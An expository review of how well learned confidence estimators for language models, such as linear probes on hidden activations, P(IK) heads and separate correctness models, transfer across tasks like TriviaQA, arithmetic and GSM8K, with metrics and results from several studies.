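# Cross-task transfer of learned confidence estimators for language models

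## What a learned confidence estimator is and how its transfer is measured

A learned confidence estimator is a function that scores how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. To build one, researchers ask the model hundreds or thousands of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a classifier to predict the marks. These estimators work reasonably well on new questions from the same dataset, but it is much less clear whether one trained on trivia, for example, also predicts errors in arithmetic or code.

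Nobody has graded examples of everything users ask, so a deployed estimator will be used on questions unlike those in its training set. Transfer also bears on how language models work. An estimator that worked on every task would suggest that a model has a single internal signal of its own correctness, though researchers disagree about what a failure to transfer would show.

One reason to train a separate function is that the probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes don't always measure confidence in its answer. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) explain that on a multiple-choice test a single token carries the answer, so its probability is a usable confidence. In a free-form answer, the probability is spread over every way of phrasing the same thing, so a low value may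 mean only that the wording was unusual. They also prompted open-source models to state their confidence and found that the stated confidences were poorly calibrated, even for the more capable models.

Four question sets come up repeatedly in this work:

- TriviaQA has trivia questions on a wide spread of topics, with short free-form answers. It is the most common training set.
- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the sciences, humanities and social sciences.
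- TruthfulQA has questions for which a popular misconception supplies a ready wrong answer.
- GSM8K has school-level word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.

### Four kinds of estimator

Most estimators read the model's hidden activations. As a language model processes text, it holds a vector of numbers for each token at each layer (3,584 numbers in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector, as it is updated from layer to layer, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector at the last token of a question can therefore hold much of what the model has computed about the whole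 question.

A linear probe is the simplest estimator that uses these vectors. The language model stays fixed, and the researcher fits one weight per number in the vector. The usual method is logistic regression, which turns an activation *h* into a probability:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta^\top h+b)}}$$

The weights *θ* give the direction along which the probe separates right from wrong, and *b* shifts the cut-off. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, fit them by minimising

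$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_i+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where *N* is the number of graded answers and *q* is the probability that the probe gives to the mark an answer really received: *P*(correct) if the answer was right, and one minus that if it was wrong. The first term penalises confident mistakes, and the second keeps the weights small.

The alternative needs no optimisation at all. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the activations from correctly answered questions, average those from incorrectly answered ones, and subtract:

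$$w=\mu_{\text{correct}}-\mu_{\text{incorrect}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. The score is a position along a line, with no claim to be a probability.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions in the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) shows how this can happen when the activations also vary along an unrelated feature whose direction partly overlaps with the one of interest. Logistic regression, unlike the difference of means, tilts its direction to cancel the interference. The tilt helps on new items from the same dataset, and Marks and Tegmark add a similar correction to their difference-of-means probe for that case only. There is no particular reason to expect the tilt to help on another dataset, where the unrelated feature may vary differently.

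Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, added an output head beside the one that predicts the next token and trained it to estimate P(IK), the "probability that I know" the answer. They trained the whole model along with the head, so the model's activations could also change to improve the estimate.

Training a fine-tuned predictor also changes the model, though usually only a small part of it. Kapoor and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In one version, the adapted model feeds a small classifier. In another, it reads the question, the proposed answer and a query about whether that answer is correct, and the estimator uses the probability of the token that stands for "yes" as its confidence. This second version is a trained form of P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues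 obtained from prompting alone. Kapoor and colleagues compared both versions with a probe on frozen activations (a small neural network, not a linear probe) to find out how much of the needed information the model already contained before fine-tuning.

The last kind of estimator is a separate model that estimates whether an answer is right without access to the answering model's activations. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight different language models. The resulting correctness model reads a question, the name of the model that answered and the full response, and outputs a probability that the response is right. A model that predicts success from the question text alone is called an assessor. Assessors can be very simple. Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to a general-purpose text embedding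 of each question. An assessor is a useful check on a probe, because whatever it can predict does not require the answering model's activations.

### What the score refers to

Researchers use similar tools for three different prediction targets and sometimes conflate them. One of Cencerrado and colleagues' test sets, for example, includes the question of which country the city of Hungerford is in.

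An estimator can take only the question as input and predict, before the model answers, the chance that the answer will be right. Studies label the questions for this task differently. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question with some randomness and used the share that were correct as the label, so a question the model got right 20 times in 30 was labeled 2/3. Cencerrado and colleagues took a single answer to each question with the randomness turned off and labeled it right or wrong.

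Once the model has replied, say with "Ireland", an estimator can instead score that particular answer. It then has more information to use, including the wording of the reply and the activations at the answer. It can also distinguish a good answer to a hard question from a bad one, which an estimator given only the question cannot do.

The remaining target is the truth of a statement given to the model, such as "The city of Hungerford is in Portugal", and the model produces no answer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains logistic-regression probes on such statements, sometimes preceded by a question asking the model whether the statement is correct. The label is the same for every model, whereas the labels for the other two targets record what one model did and must be redone for a different model. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that their models were very likely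 to understand, to limit the influence of model ability, and they distinguish a statement's truth from whether a model answers a question correctly. A probe could separate true statements from false ones perfectly and still be useless for predicting which hard questions the model will get wrong.

### Ranking and calibration

An estimator can correctly rank answers from least to most likely to be right but still give them inaccurate confidence scores. This kind of failure affects the three standard measures differently.

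AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence scores are from accuracy, so zero is ideal. Researchers compute it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

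The Brier score responds to both. With *p* as the stated probability and *c* as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, it is

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-c_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and an estimator that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25.

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. An estimator scores four answers on its training task and four on a new task. Two answers on each task are right and two are wrong.

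| Answer | Score on the old task | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Both right answers score higher than both wrong ones on each task, so AUROC is 1 in both columns. But average confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.21 while accuracy stays at 0.5, so the estimator goes from overconfident by 0.20 to underconfident by 0.29. The Brier score worsens from 0.165 to 0.216. A rule of accepting answers that score above 0.7 separates right from wrong answers perfectly on the old task, but rejects every answer on the new one, including the right ones.

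Some learned estimators rank well on a new task even though their cut-off or calibration does not transfer. Cencerrado and colleagues trained a direction on TriviaQA for the model Ministral 8B and tested it on questions about which country a city belongs to. Its AUROC was good, at 0.840, but when they turned the score into a yes-or-no prediction using a cut-off set on the trivia data, accuracy was 0.500, which is chance level. A direction trained on the city questions reached an accuracy of 0.774. Xiao and colleagues found a milder case. Their correctness model, trained on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA, matched the AUROC of one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 against 0.023. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) reports a similar pattern when only the language changes. Probes trained on English questions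 still rank questions usefully in other languages, but their Brier scores and ECE are clearly worse than those of probes trained in the language concerned.

Bad calibration is easier to fix than bad ranking. Given some graded answers from the new task, rescaling the scores without changing their order can correct calibration and leave AUROC unchanged, but it can't fix an estimator that ranks the answers wrongly. Xiao and colleagues used 5% of the target dataset for this rescaling and reduced ECE to 0.031.

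ECE also has weaknesses. Its value depends on the choice of bins. In the invented example, one bin gives errors of 0.20 and 0.29 for the two tasks, while two equal bins give 0.35 and 0.36, which makes the estimator look almost equally bad on both. An estimator that outputs 0.5 for every answer would also get a perfect ECE of zero on both tasks, even though it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on the Brier score and a related measure, log loss, partly to stop a constant guess from looking strong.

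AUROC also depends on which cases are compared. When it is pooled over a whole dataset, an estimator can raise its score by telling easy questions from hard ones. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) instead compares passing and failing attempts at the same problem. An estimator that takes only the question as input gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so its AUROC on this comparison would be 0.5, however well it separated easy problems from hard ones.

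### How researchers test transfer

In the basic experiment, researchers train one estimator on each of several datasets and test every estimator on every dataset. The results form a table. The diagonal holds the in-distribution results, where the test items are new but come from the training dataset, and the other cells hold the out-of-distribution results. Azizian and colleagues filled in such a table for seven datasets, and Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) did so for ten in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*.

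An off-diagonal score is hard to interpret on its own because some tasks are hard for any estimator. It needs to be compared with the score of an estimator trained on the target task and tested on the same questions. The difference between the two scores is the transfer gap. In Cencerrado and colleagues' results for Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier trained on trivia had similarly low accuracy on simple sums (0.520) and GSM8K (0.500). Classifiers trained on the target task reached 0.943 on the sums but only 0.671 on GSM8K, so the transferred classifier had missed a very strong signal on the sums and a much weaker one on GSM8K. Its AUROC on the sums was 0.835, which shows that it still ranked most answers correctly but used the wrong cut-off. On GSM8K its AUROC was 0.499, so its ranking was no better than chance.

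"Out-of-distribution" also covers shifts of very different sizes. Moving from TriviaQA to another question-answering dataset is a much smaller shift than moving to a different type of task, and a single average over both would be a poor measure of either. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) groups its datasets into question answering, verification and multiple choice, and reports transfer within a group separately from transfer between groups.

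If a probe trained on one dataset fails elsewhere, the cause might be some quirk of that dataset. The leave-one-out test addresses this by training the probe jointly on every dataset except the target. A cue that works on only one of the training datasets then helps less, so the probe should rely more on features the tasks share. The test is less demanding when the training data includes tasks similar to the target. Azizian and colleagues' seven datasets include two of mathematical problems, GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP, so a probe that has never seen GSM8K has still trained on arithmetic. Kadavath and colleagues also held out GSM8K in one experiment but had arithmetic in the training data.

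A transferred estimator should also beat simpler predictors. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, but prompt length alone gives 0.657, so some of the probe's performance could come from prompt length. Orgad and colleagues subtract the score of a baseline computed from the model's output probabilities, and count only the remainder as evidence that the probe has found information beyond those probabilities.

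In their table, they report the larger of AUROC and one minus AUROC to catch signals that reverse between datasets. A probe that ranks answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, therefore appears as 0.7. This is reasonable for testing whether the activations contain related information, but someone using the probe on a new task without graded answers would not know to flip it. The measure also cannot fall below 0.5, so random variation around chance looks like slight success.

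Choosing the layer with data from the target task can also help a transferred probe. Cencerrado and colleagues chose each model's layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions set aside for this purpose and no data from the target datasets. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best on each target dataset, then trained the probes from the other datasets at that position. This gave their transferred probes a small advantage that a probe applied to a task without graded answers would not have.

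## Predicting success from the question alone

An estimator that uses only the question can run before the model starts to answer. A system could use it to pass a hard question to a stronger model or a person without first generating a bad answer. This work started with the P(IK) experiment by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained an estimator on trivia and then tested it on arithmetic, stories, code and word problems.

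### How P(IK) training works

They considered having the model state its confidence as text, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, hoping that a few examples in the prompt would help it adapt to new tasks. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they instead added an output head that gives a score at every token. They used only the score at the last token of the question, both for training and for the final prediction.

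The label was the share of 30 sampled answers that were right, and it entered the training set as copies: a question with 20 right answers appeared 20 times marked "I know" and 10 times marked "I don't know". For a question with *k* right answers, the average loss over the copies is

$$-\left[\frac{k}{30}\log p+\left(1-\frac{k}{30}\right)\log(1-p)\right]$$

where *p* is the predicted P(IK). The loss is smallest at *p* = *k*/30, so the copies do the same job as a fractional label. These labels are noisy, and Kadavath and colleagues found that they needed unusually large training batches.

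Because training changed the whole model along with the head, good transfer could mean either that the model already had a general signal or that fine-tuning created one.

The target is also a success rate, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, so its label would be about 0.75 whether or not it knew what "composite" meant.

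### From trivia to other tasks

The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and none had any fine-tuning for chat. Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of the estimator on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks together: TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. In LAMBADA, the model reads a passage from a story and fills in a missing word. In the Python task, it gets the start of a real file from GitHub and has to complete a function so that the tests pass. Neither version trained on GSM8K. The results for the 52-billion-parameter model were:

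| Test task | AUROC: trivia only | AUROC: four tasks | Brier: trivia only | Brier: four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained estimator ranked arithmetic questions better than it ranked new trivia questions, probably because the arithmetic set is easy to rank. Its questions range from 4 plus 9 to 622 × 363 − 596, so an estimator could score well just by separating short sums from long ones. The transfer is still interesting because training on trivia teaches an estimator nothing about large numbers. The model may represent the difficulty of an obscure question and a long multiplication in a similar way.

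Calibration was much worse than ranking. The trivia-trained estimator was mostly underconfident on new tasks, and its Brier score was worse on arithmetic than on Python, even though it ranked the arithmetic questions far better.

The estimator did worst on LAMBADA, where its scores were uniformly low. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. If it had given every passage a score of 0.2, for example, a Brier score of 0.431 would mean the model could answer about 65% of the passages correctly. Kadavath and colleagues don't explain why the scores were so low. One possible reason is that a story with a blank in it is very different from a trivia question, and the new head had no examples of such prompts that deserved a high score. Uniformly low scores alone wouldn't explain the AUROC of only 0.606, because lowering every score by the same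 amount leaves AUROC unchanged. Training on all four tasks largely fixed both problems.

GSM8K is the only dataset in the table that was new to both estimators. Training on four tasks instead of only trivia raised AUROC there from 0.624 to 0.752, so more varied training helped on a new task. Kadavath and colleagues point out that the Brier scores for GSM8K are misleadingly good, because the model failed most of the problems and low confidence was usually right. The trivia-trained estimator was mostly underconfident on GSM8K, and the four-task estimator was overconfident.

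For estimators trained only on trivia, AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python generally rose with model size. Only the largest model was tested on GSM8K, which was too hard for the smaller ones. The trend is hard to interpret because three things change with size. A larger model may have a better internal signal, the estimator built from it is also larger and more capable, and the model gets different questions right, which changes the labels.

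### Documents and hints

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) responds to information in the prompt. They asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. They had trained the estimator on questions without articles, so this rise was also a kind of transfer.

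The effect held on average across TriviaQA questions, each of which comes with relevant Wikipedia text. This comparison was between a relevant article and no article, so it doesn't rule out that any background text would raise P(IK) somewhat. Shorter articles raised P(IK) more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them, so the score doesn't seem to rise simply with the amount of text.

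An experiment with GSM8K deals with the worry more directly. Kadavath and colleagues added hints to the word problems and compared three types:

- Good hints came from a correct worked solution. Showing more of the solution generally raised P(IK), and did so more consistently for the estimator trained on four tasks than for the one trained on trivia.
- Bad hints were the model's own attempts that had ended in a wrong answer. P(IK) was lower than with good hints, but the estimator was partly fooled.
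- Irrelevant hints were solutions to other problems. These lowered P(IK).

An irrelevant hint makes the prompt longer and adds arithmetic to it, just as a good hint does. Since the irrelevant hint lowered the score, the four-task estimator must have detected something about whether the hint was relevant to the problem. An estimator that only recognises obscure topics would probably not do this. The result doesn't show that P(IK) measures the particular model's own knowledge, though, and an experiment with two differently pretrained models found only a small effect of that kind.

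### Linear probes on six open models

P(IK) training changes the whole model, so it can't show what was in the model beforehand. Cencerrado and colleagues kept their models fixed and used the difference-of-means direction, computed from activations at the end of the question, before the model generates its first token. They studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and learned each model's direction from TriviaQA.

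They then tested it on five other datasets. Notable People asks for a person's year of birth, Cities asks which country a city is in, and Medals asks which country won gold in a given Olympic event. The arithmetic questions ask for a single addition, subtraction or multiplication, such as 531 times 955. The last dataset was GSM8K. The AUROCs were:

| Model | TriviaQA | Notable People | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
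|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

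For five of the six models, the trivia direction ranked Cities questions better than it ranked new trivia questions, and the same was true of arithmetic questions. Trivia questions are probably harder to rank because they cover so many subjects. Among the factual datasets, the direction did worst on Medals. This is partly due to the dataset itself, since even classifiers trained on Medals had accuracies of only 0.64 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance.

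Computing a difference of means from 10,000 stored activations takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. Cencerrado and colleagues also varied the number of trivia questions used for training and found that performance on arithmetic needed the most data. They suggest that arithmetic errors come in many forms, so it takes a lot of averaging to cancel the variation between them. This explanation seems a little odd, since the training examples were all trivia and contained no arithmetic errors. Alternatively, the part of the trivia direction that matters for arithmetic may be small, so that the noise in an estimate from a few hundred questions obscures it.

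#### Where "I don't know" falls

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. These questions scored lower than those the model answered incorrectly. Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction measures confidence, with "I don't know" at the bottom of the scale.

"I don't know" was marked as incorrect in the training data, so any such replies to trivia questions helped determine the direction. Replies on other datasets are better evidence. On Notable People, Mistral 7B's lowest-scoring wrong answers included an "I don't know", and its highest-scoring right answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The lowest-scoring right answers included those for the actors Jim Carter and David Keith. The question about A. A. Milne also scored high, but the model put his birth ten years late.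 These results fit a confidence signal, but they would also fit a signal of how famous the person is. The two are hard to separate here because famous people's birth years appear more often in training data.

#### Training on each of the other datasets

Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a direction on each dataset and tested it on all the others. The direction trained on TriviaQA transferred best overall, except to Medals and GSM8K. Directions trained on the smaller datasets were much less reliable. Those from Cities and Notable People transferred well in some cases, while others worked only on their own dataset.

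The angles between the directions show a similar pattern. Most of the directions learned from the small datasets were close to perpendicular to one another. The main exception was Cities and Notable People, whose directions were closer to each other and to the trivia direction. Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that probes trained on some of the small datasets learn cues specific to that dataset, whereas TriviaQA is too varied for such cues to work. That seems plausible, because questions about which country a city is in have only a few features that could vary with difficulty, and a probe can do well by learning those.

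Llama 3.3 70B had good transfer between more pairs of datasets than any other model. This agrees with the size trend in P(IK), but Llama was the only model above 32 billion parameters, so this result alone is weak evidence for a trend.

### Sums and word problems

In these results, trivia-trained estimators worked on simple arithmetic but did poorly on GSM8K, so they did not fail on mathematics in general. Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may rely on separate internal mechanisms for checking answers, but their own probes did about as well on simple arithmetic, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, as on Cities. On GSM8K, the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. Kadavath and colleagues found the same split with a different method and a different model, at 0.928 for arithmetic and 0.624 for GSM8K.

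"Fails on mathematics" is too coarse a description. Obvious features of an arithmetic problem, such as the operation and the size of the numbers, are good predictors of whether the model will get it right. The difficulty of a word problem depends on how many steps it takes and how they fit together, which a model may not have worked out by the end of the question. Obvious features can't fully explain the arithmetic result, however, because a text-only assessor trained on the same trivia was near or below chance on arithmetic.

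GSM8K might also be a dataset on which no probe of this kind does well. Classifiers that Cencerrado and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself had accuracies of 0.65 to 0.67 across the six models, compared with 0.83 to 0.96 for classifiers trained on arithmetic and tested on it. The GSM8K accuracies are still similar to those for most of the models on Medals, whereas classifiers trained on trivia had accuracies of 0.50 on GSM8K for every model. This suggests that there is a modest signal on GSM8K and that the trivia direction misses most of it.

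Some of the loss comes from reading the wrong layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer for trivia was layer 76 of 80. Arithmetic and GSM8K both did best at layer 32, which raised AUROC from 0.835 to 0.979 on arithmetic and from 0.499 to 0.625 on GSM8K. Choosing these layers requires graded answers from the target task, and even with the best layer for each model, AUROC on GSM8K was only 0.55 to 0.68. Asking the models for a percentage confidence before they answered was no better, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60.

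The prompt also matters. Cencerrado and colleagues put examples before each GSM8K problem that gave only a final number, and the models got between 11% and 44% of the problems right. Kadavath and colleagues' examples included the reasoning. A probe that fails without worked examples is failing to predict which word problems a model can solve more or less in one go, which is a rather different skill from solving them step by step.

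### Predicting a success rate

More recent models solve nearly all of GSM8K when they can write out their reasoning. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested probes under those conditions in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. Their linear probe uses the activations at the last token of the input, averaged over all layers. Like the probes above, it relies only on the question, but it doesn't require choosing a layer.

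They trained the probes to predict a success rate, as in P(IK), and estimated it from 100 sampled answers to each question. Their Brier score compares the prediction *s* with this rate *μ*:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\mu_i)^2$$

They call this capability calibration, as opposed to calibration against the correctness of a single answer. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, a prediction of 0.6 has zero error on this measure. The same prediction would have an average Brier score of 0.24 if judged against single answers, and no prediction based on the question could do better. The difference is the variance in whether the model's answers are right. These scores are therefore lower than ordinary Brier scores and aren't comparable with those in the P(IK) table.

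Yang and colleagues trained and tested on seven datasets with three models. The table gives some of the Brier scores for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. SimpleQA contains very hard factual questions, and MATH contains mathematics problems harder than those in GSM8K. The bottom row gives the model's own accuracy on each test set.

| Trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
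| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.121 |
| SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.534 | 0.451 | 0.319 |
| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| MATH | 0.263 | 0.481 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.127 |
| MMLU | 0.206 | 0.235 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Model accuracy | 49% | 2% | 93% | 90% | 70% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well within a domain, especially within mathematics, and inconsistently between domains. The bottom row suggests instead that transfer tends to look good when the model has similar accuracy on the two datasets and terrible when it doesn't. The model gets nearly every SimpleQA question wrong and nearly every GSM8K question right, and the probe trained on SimpleQA had an error of 0.534 on GSM8K. Transfer in the other direction was just as bad. With gpt-oss-20b, a larger model, both errors were above 0.85, close to what a probe would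 get by always predicting failure on GSM8K or always predicting success on SimpleQA.

The subject of the questions seems to matter less. The probe trained on MMLU, a general exam, had almost the same error on GSM8K as the probe trained on GSM8K (0.038 against 0.036), and this was roughly true for the other two models. But when a model solves more than nine problems in ten, any probe that gives high scores will have a low error, even if it can't identify the problems the model will miss.

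Transfer within a domain also compares poorly with a constant guess. Someone who knew a model's average accuracy *m* on a dataset could predict *m* for every question. The Brier score would then be the variance of the success rates, which is at most *m*(1 − *m*). For Olmo on SimpleQA, that limit is 0.019, and the trivia-trained probe scored 0.040. The trivia-trained probes for the other two models also had errors about double the corresponding limit or more. Both datasets test factual knowledge, and these probes transferred much better than others in the table, but they still did worse than a well-chosen constant. In practice, someone with no graded answers wouldn't know which constant to choose.

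These errors don't reveal whether the transferred probes still ranked questions well. Yang and colleagues report rank correlations only for probes tested on the dataset they trained on. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the scores put the questions in exactly the right order of success rate, and 0 means no relationship.)

In-distribution correlations were 0.63 to 0.64 on TriviaQA and 0.54 to 0.71 on MATH, so a linear probe trained on difficult, multi-step problems can predict success on such problems from the question alone about as well as it can on trivia. The correlations on GSM8K were only 0.23 to 0.46, most likely because these models get 93% to 96% of GSM8K right, which leaves little variation in success for a probe to predict.

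Some of the probes trained on the target task are poor baselines. For Qwen3-8B, the trivia-trained probe had a lower error on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than the probe trained on GPQA (0.137 against 0.157). But the GPQA probe was trained on only 348 questions, and its rank correlation on GPQA was about zero, so the trivia probe's lower error is weak evidence of transfer.

Yang and colleagues also trained a single probe on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. It kept most of the accuracy that the two separate probes had on their own datasets. For all three models, it beat both separate probes on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but did worse on MATH than the probe trained on GSM8K alone. On MMLU, which resembles neither training set, it beat both separate probes for gpt-oss-20b and did worse than both for the other two models.

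## Probes that judge an answer already given

Estimators that run after the model answers can also use the activations at the answer. The first experiments used true and false statements written by researchers, and their results suggested that a general signal was likely. Transfer looked worse when researchers reworded the statements or graded answers that the models wrote.

### True and false statements

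Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, started from the idea that a model that predicts text well should keep some internal record of whether a sentence is true, because that affects what text is likely to follow. A classifier should be able to read this record whatever the sentence is about. For example, the text is likely to say that people once believed this if it follows "The sun orbits the Earth", but is more likely to move on to other planets after a true sentence about the Earth's orbit.

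To test this, they collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For every subject except scientific facts they worked from a table. A true statement paired an item with its own property (the atomic number of hydrogen is 1), and a false one paired it with the property from another row (the atomic number of hydrogen is 34). They trained a small neural network on the activations for five subjects and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each subject. The accuracies were:

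| Held-out subject | OPT 6.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Inventions | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Chemical elements | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Animals | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Companies | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Scientific facts | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Chance is about 0.5. The same kind of classifier averaged only 0.54 with sentence embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so surface wording doesn't explain much of the result. The table's figures are slightly high because they come from the best of five layers for each model. With the last layer, the averages were 0.64 and 0.71.

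Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the classifiers did worst on elements and animals because the models' training data contained less about them. That seems reasonable, since no classifier can recover a fact that the model never learned.

The topics differed, but nearly all the statements were short sentences built from templates. When Azaria and Mitchell tested the classifiers on 245 sentences that OPT had written, accuracy was only 0.56 to 0.64. Part of the problem was the cut-off, which led the classifiers to mark about 70% of the sentences as true when just under half were. Their AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, was somewhat better at 0.66 to 0.76. Resetting the cut-off with 30% of the new sentences raised the best accuracy to 0.71.

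*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) later applied the same classifier, trained on the same statements, to model-generated facts based on TriviaQA. The classifier did not generalise well, and resetting the cut-off gave no solid improvement.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these classifiers for LLaMA 30B, a larger model. On held-out subjects they got accuracies of 0.69 to 0.97, so the original finding held up. They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the classifiers again. The ranges below cover three layers:

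| Training data | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements on the other subjects | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.43–0.56 |
| Plain statements on all subjects, plus negated statements on one other subject | – | 0.53–0.60 | – | 0.57–0.63 |

An accuracy of 0.37 is worse than guessing. A classifier that ignored the word "doesn't" would label each negated fact the same as the original and be right only about 18% of the time. The real classifiers' accuracy was between that and chance, so the negation changed their scores, but often not by enough to reverse the label.

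The second row is more damaging because these classifiers did only a little better than chance despite training on examples of both the content and the grammar. Their training data included the plain version of every fact and, for the facts test, 550 negated statements about companies.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers had learned some other property that matches truth in the training data. They list many candidates, such as being true and containing no negation, being true and commonly believed, or being either true or asserted in textbooks. All of these give nearly the same labels on simple, uncontroversial sentences. More varied sentences can remove some of the ambiguity, but some will remain because researchers can only train on statements whose truth they are sure of.

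Azaria and Mitchell give two examples of false sentences that their classifier scored low: "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both contain a negation, so a classifier that gave low scores to all negated sentences would have done the same.

Training probes without labels didn't help. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. The probes were 50% to 57% accurate, and they usually met this requirement by learning which of the two sentences contained the negation.

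#### Does the model or the classifier fail?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed the failure to the language models. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about one subject and tested them on negated statements about the same subject, using six subjects and eight Llama models. They counted a subject as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

The probes succeeded on no subjects for Llama 2 7B, four each for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. For the more capable models, the kind of probe made almost no difference. These results fit Levinstein and Herrmann's reasonably well, since LLaMA 30B belongs to an earlier generation than any of these models.

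However, even an AUROC of 0.55 would count as a success, and an estimator that ranked answers that badly would be nearly useless. The trend with capability is more convincing than the individual successes.

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 0.83 on new subjects in the same model, Llama 2 7B. The two groups used different layers and classifiers, but a probe can apparently transfer well to new subjects in a model where it fails on negation. Good transfer between subjects therefore doesn't show that a probe detects truth in general.

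### Reading the answer tokens

In all of these experiments except the one with OPT's own sentences, the models read statements they had not written. A confidence estimator has to judge the model's own answers, which are often long. If a model writes that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city with a long history, the last token has little to do with whether "Hartford" is right.

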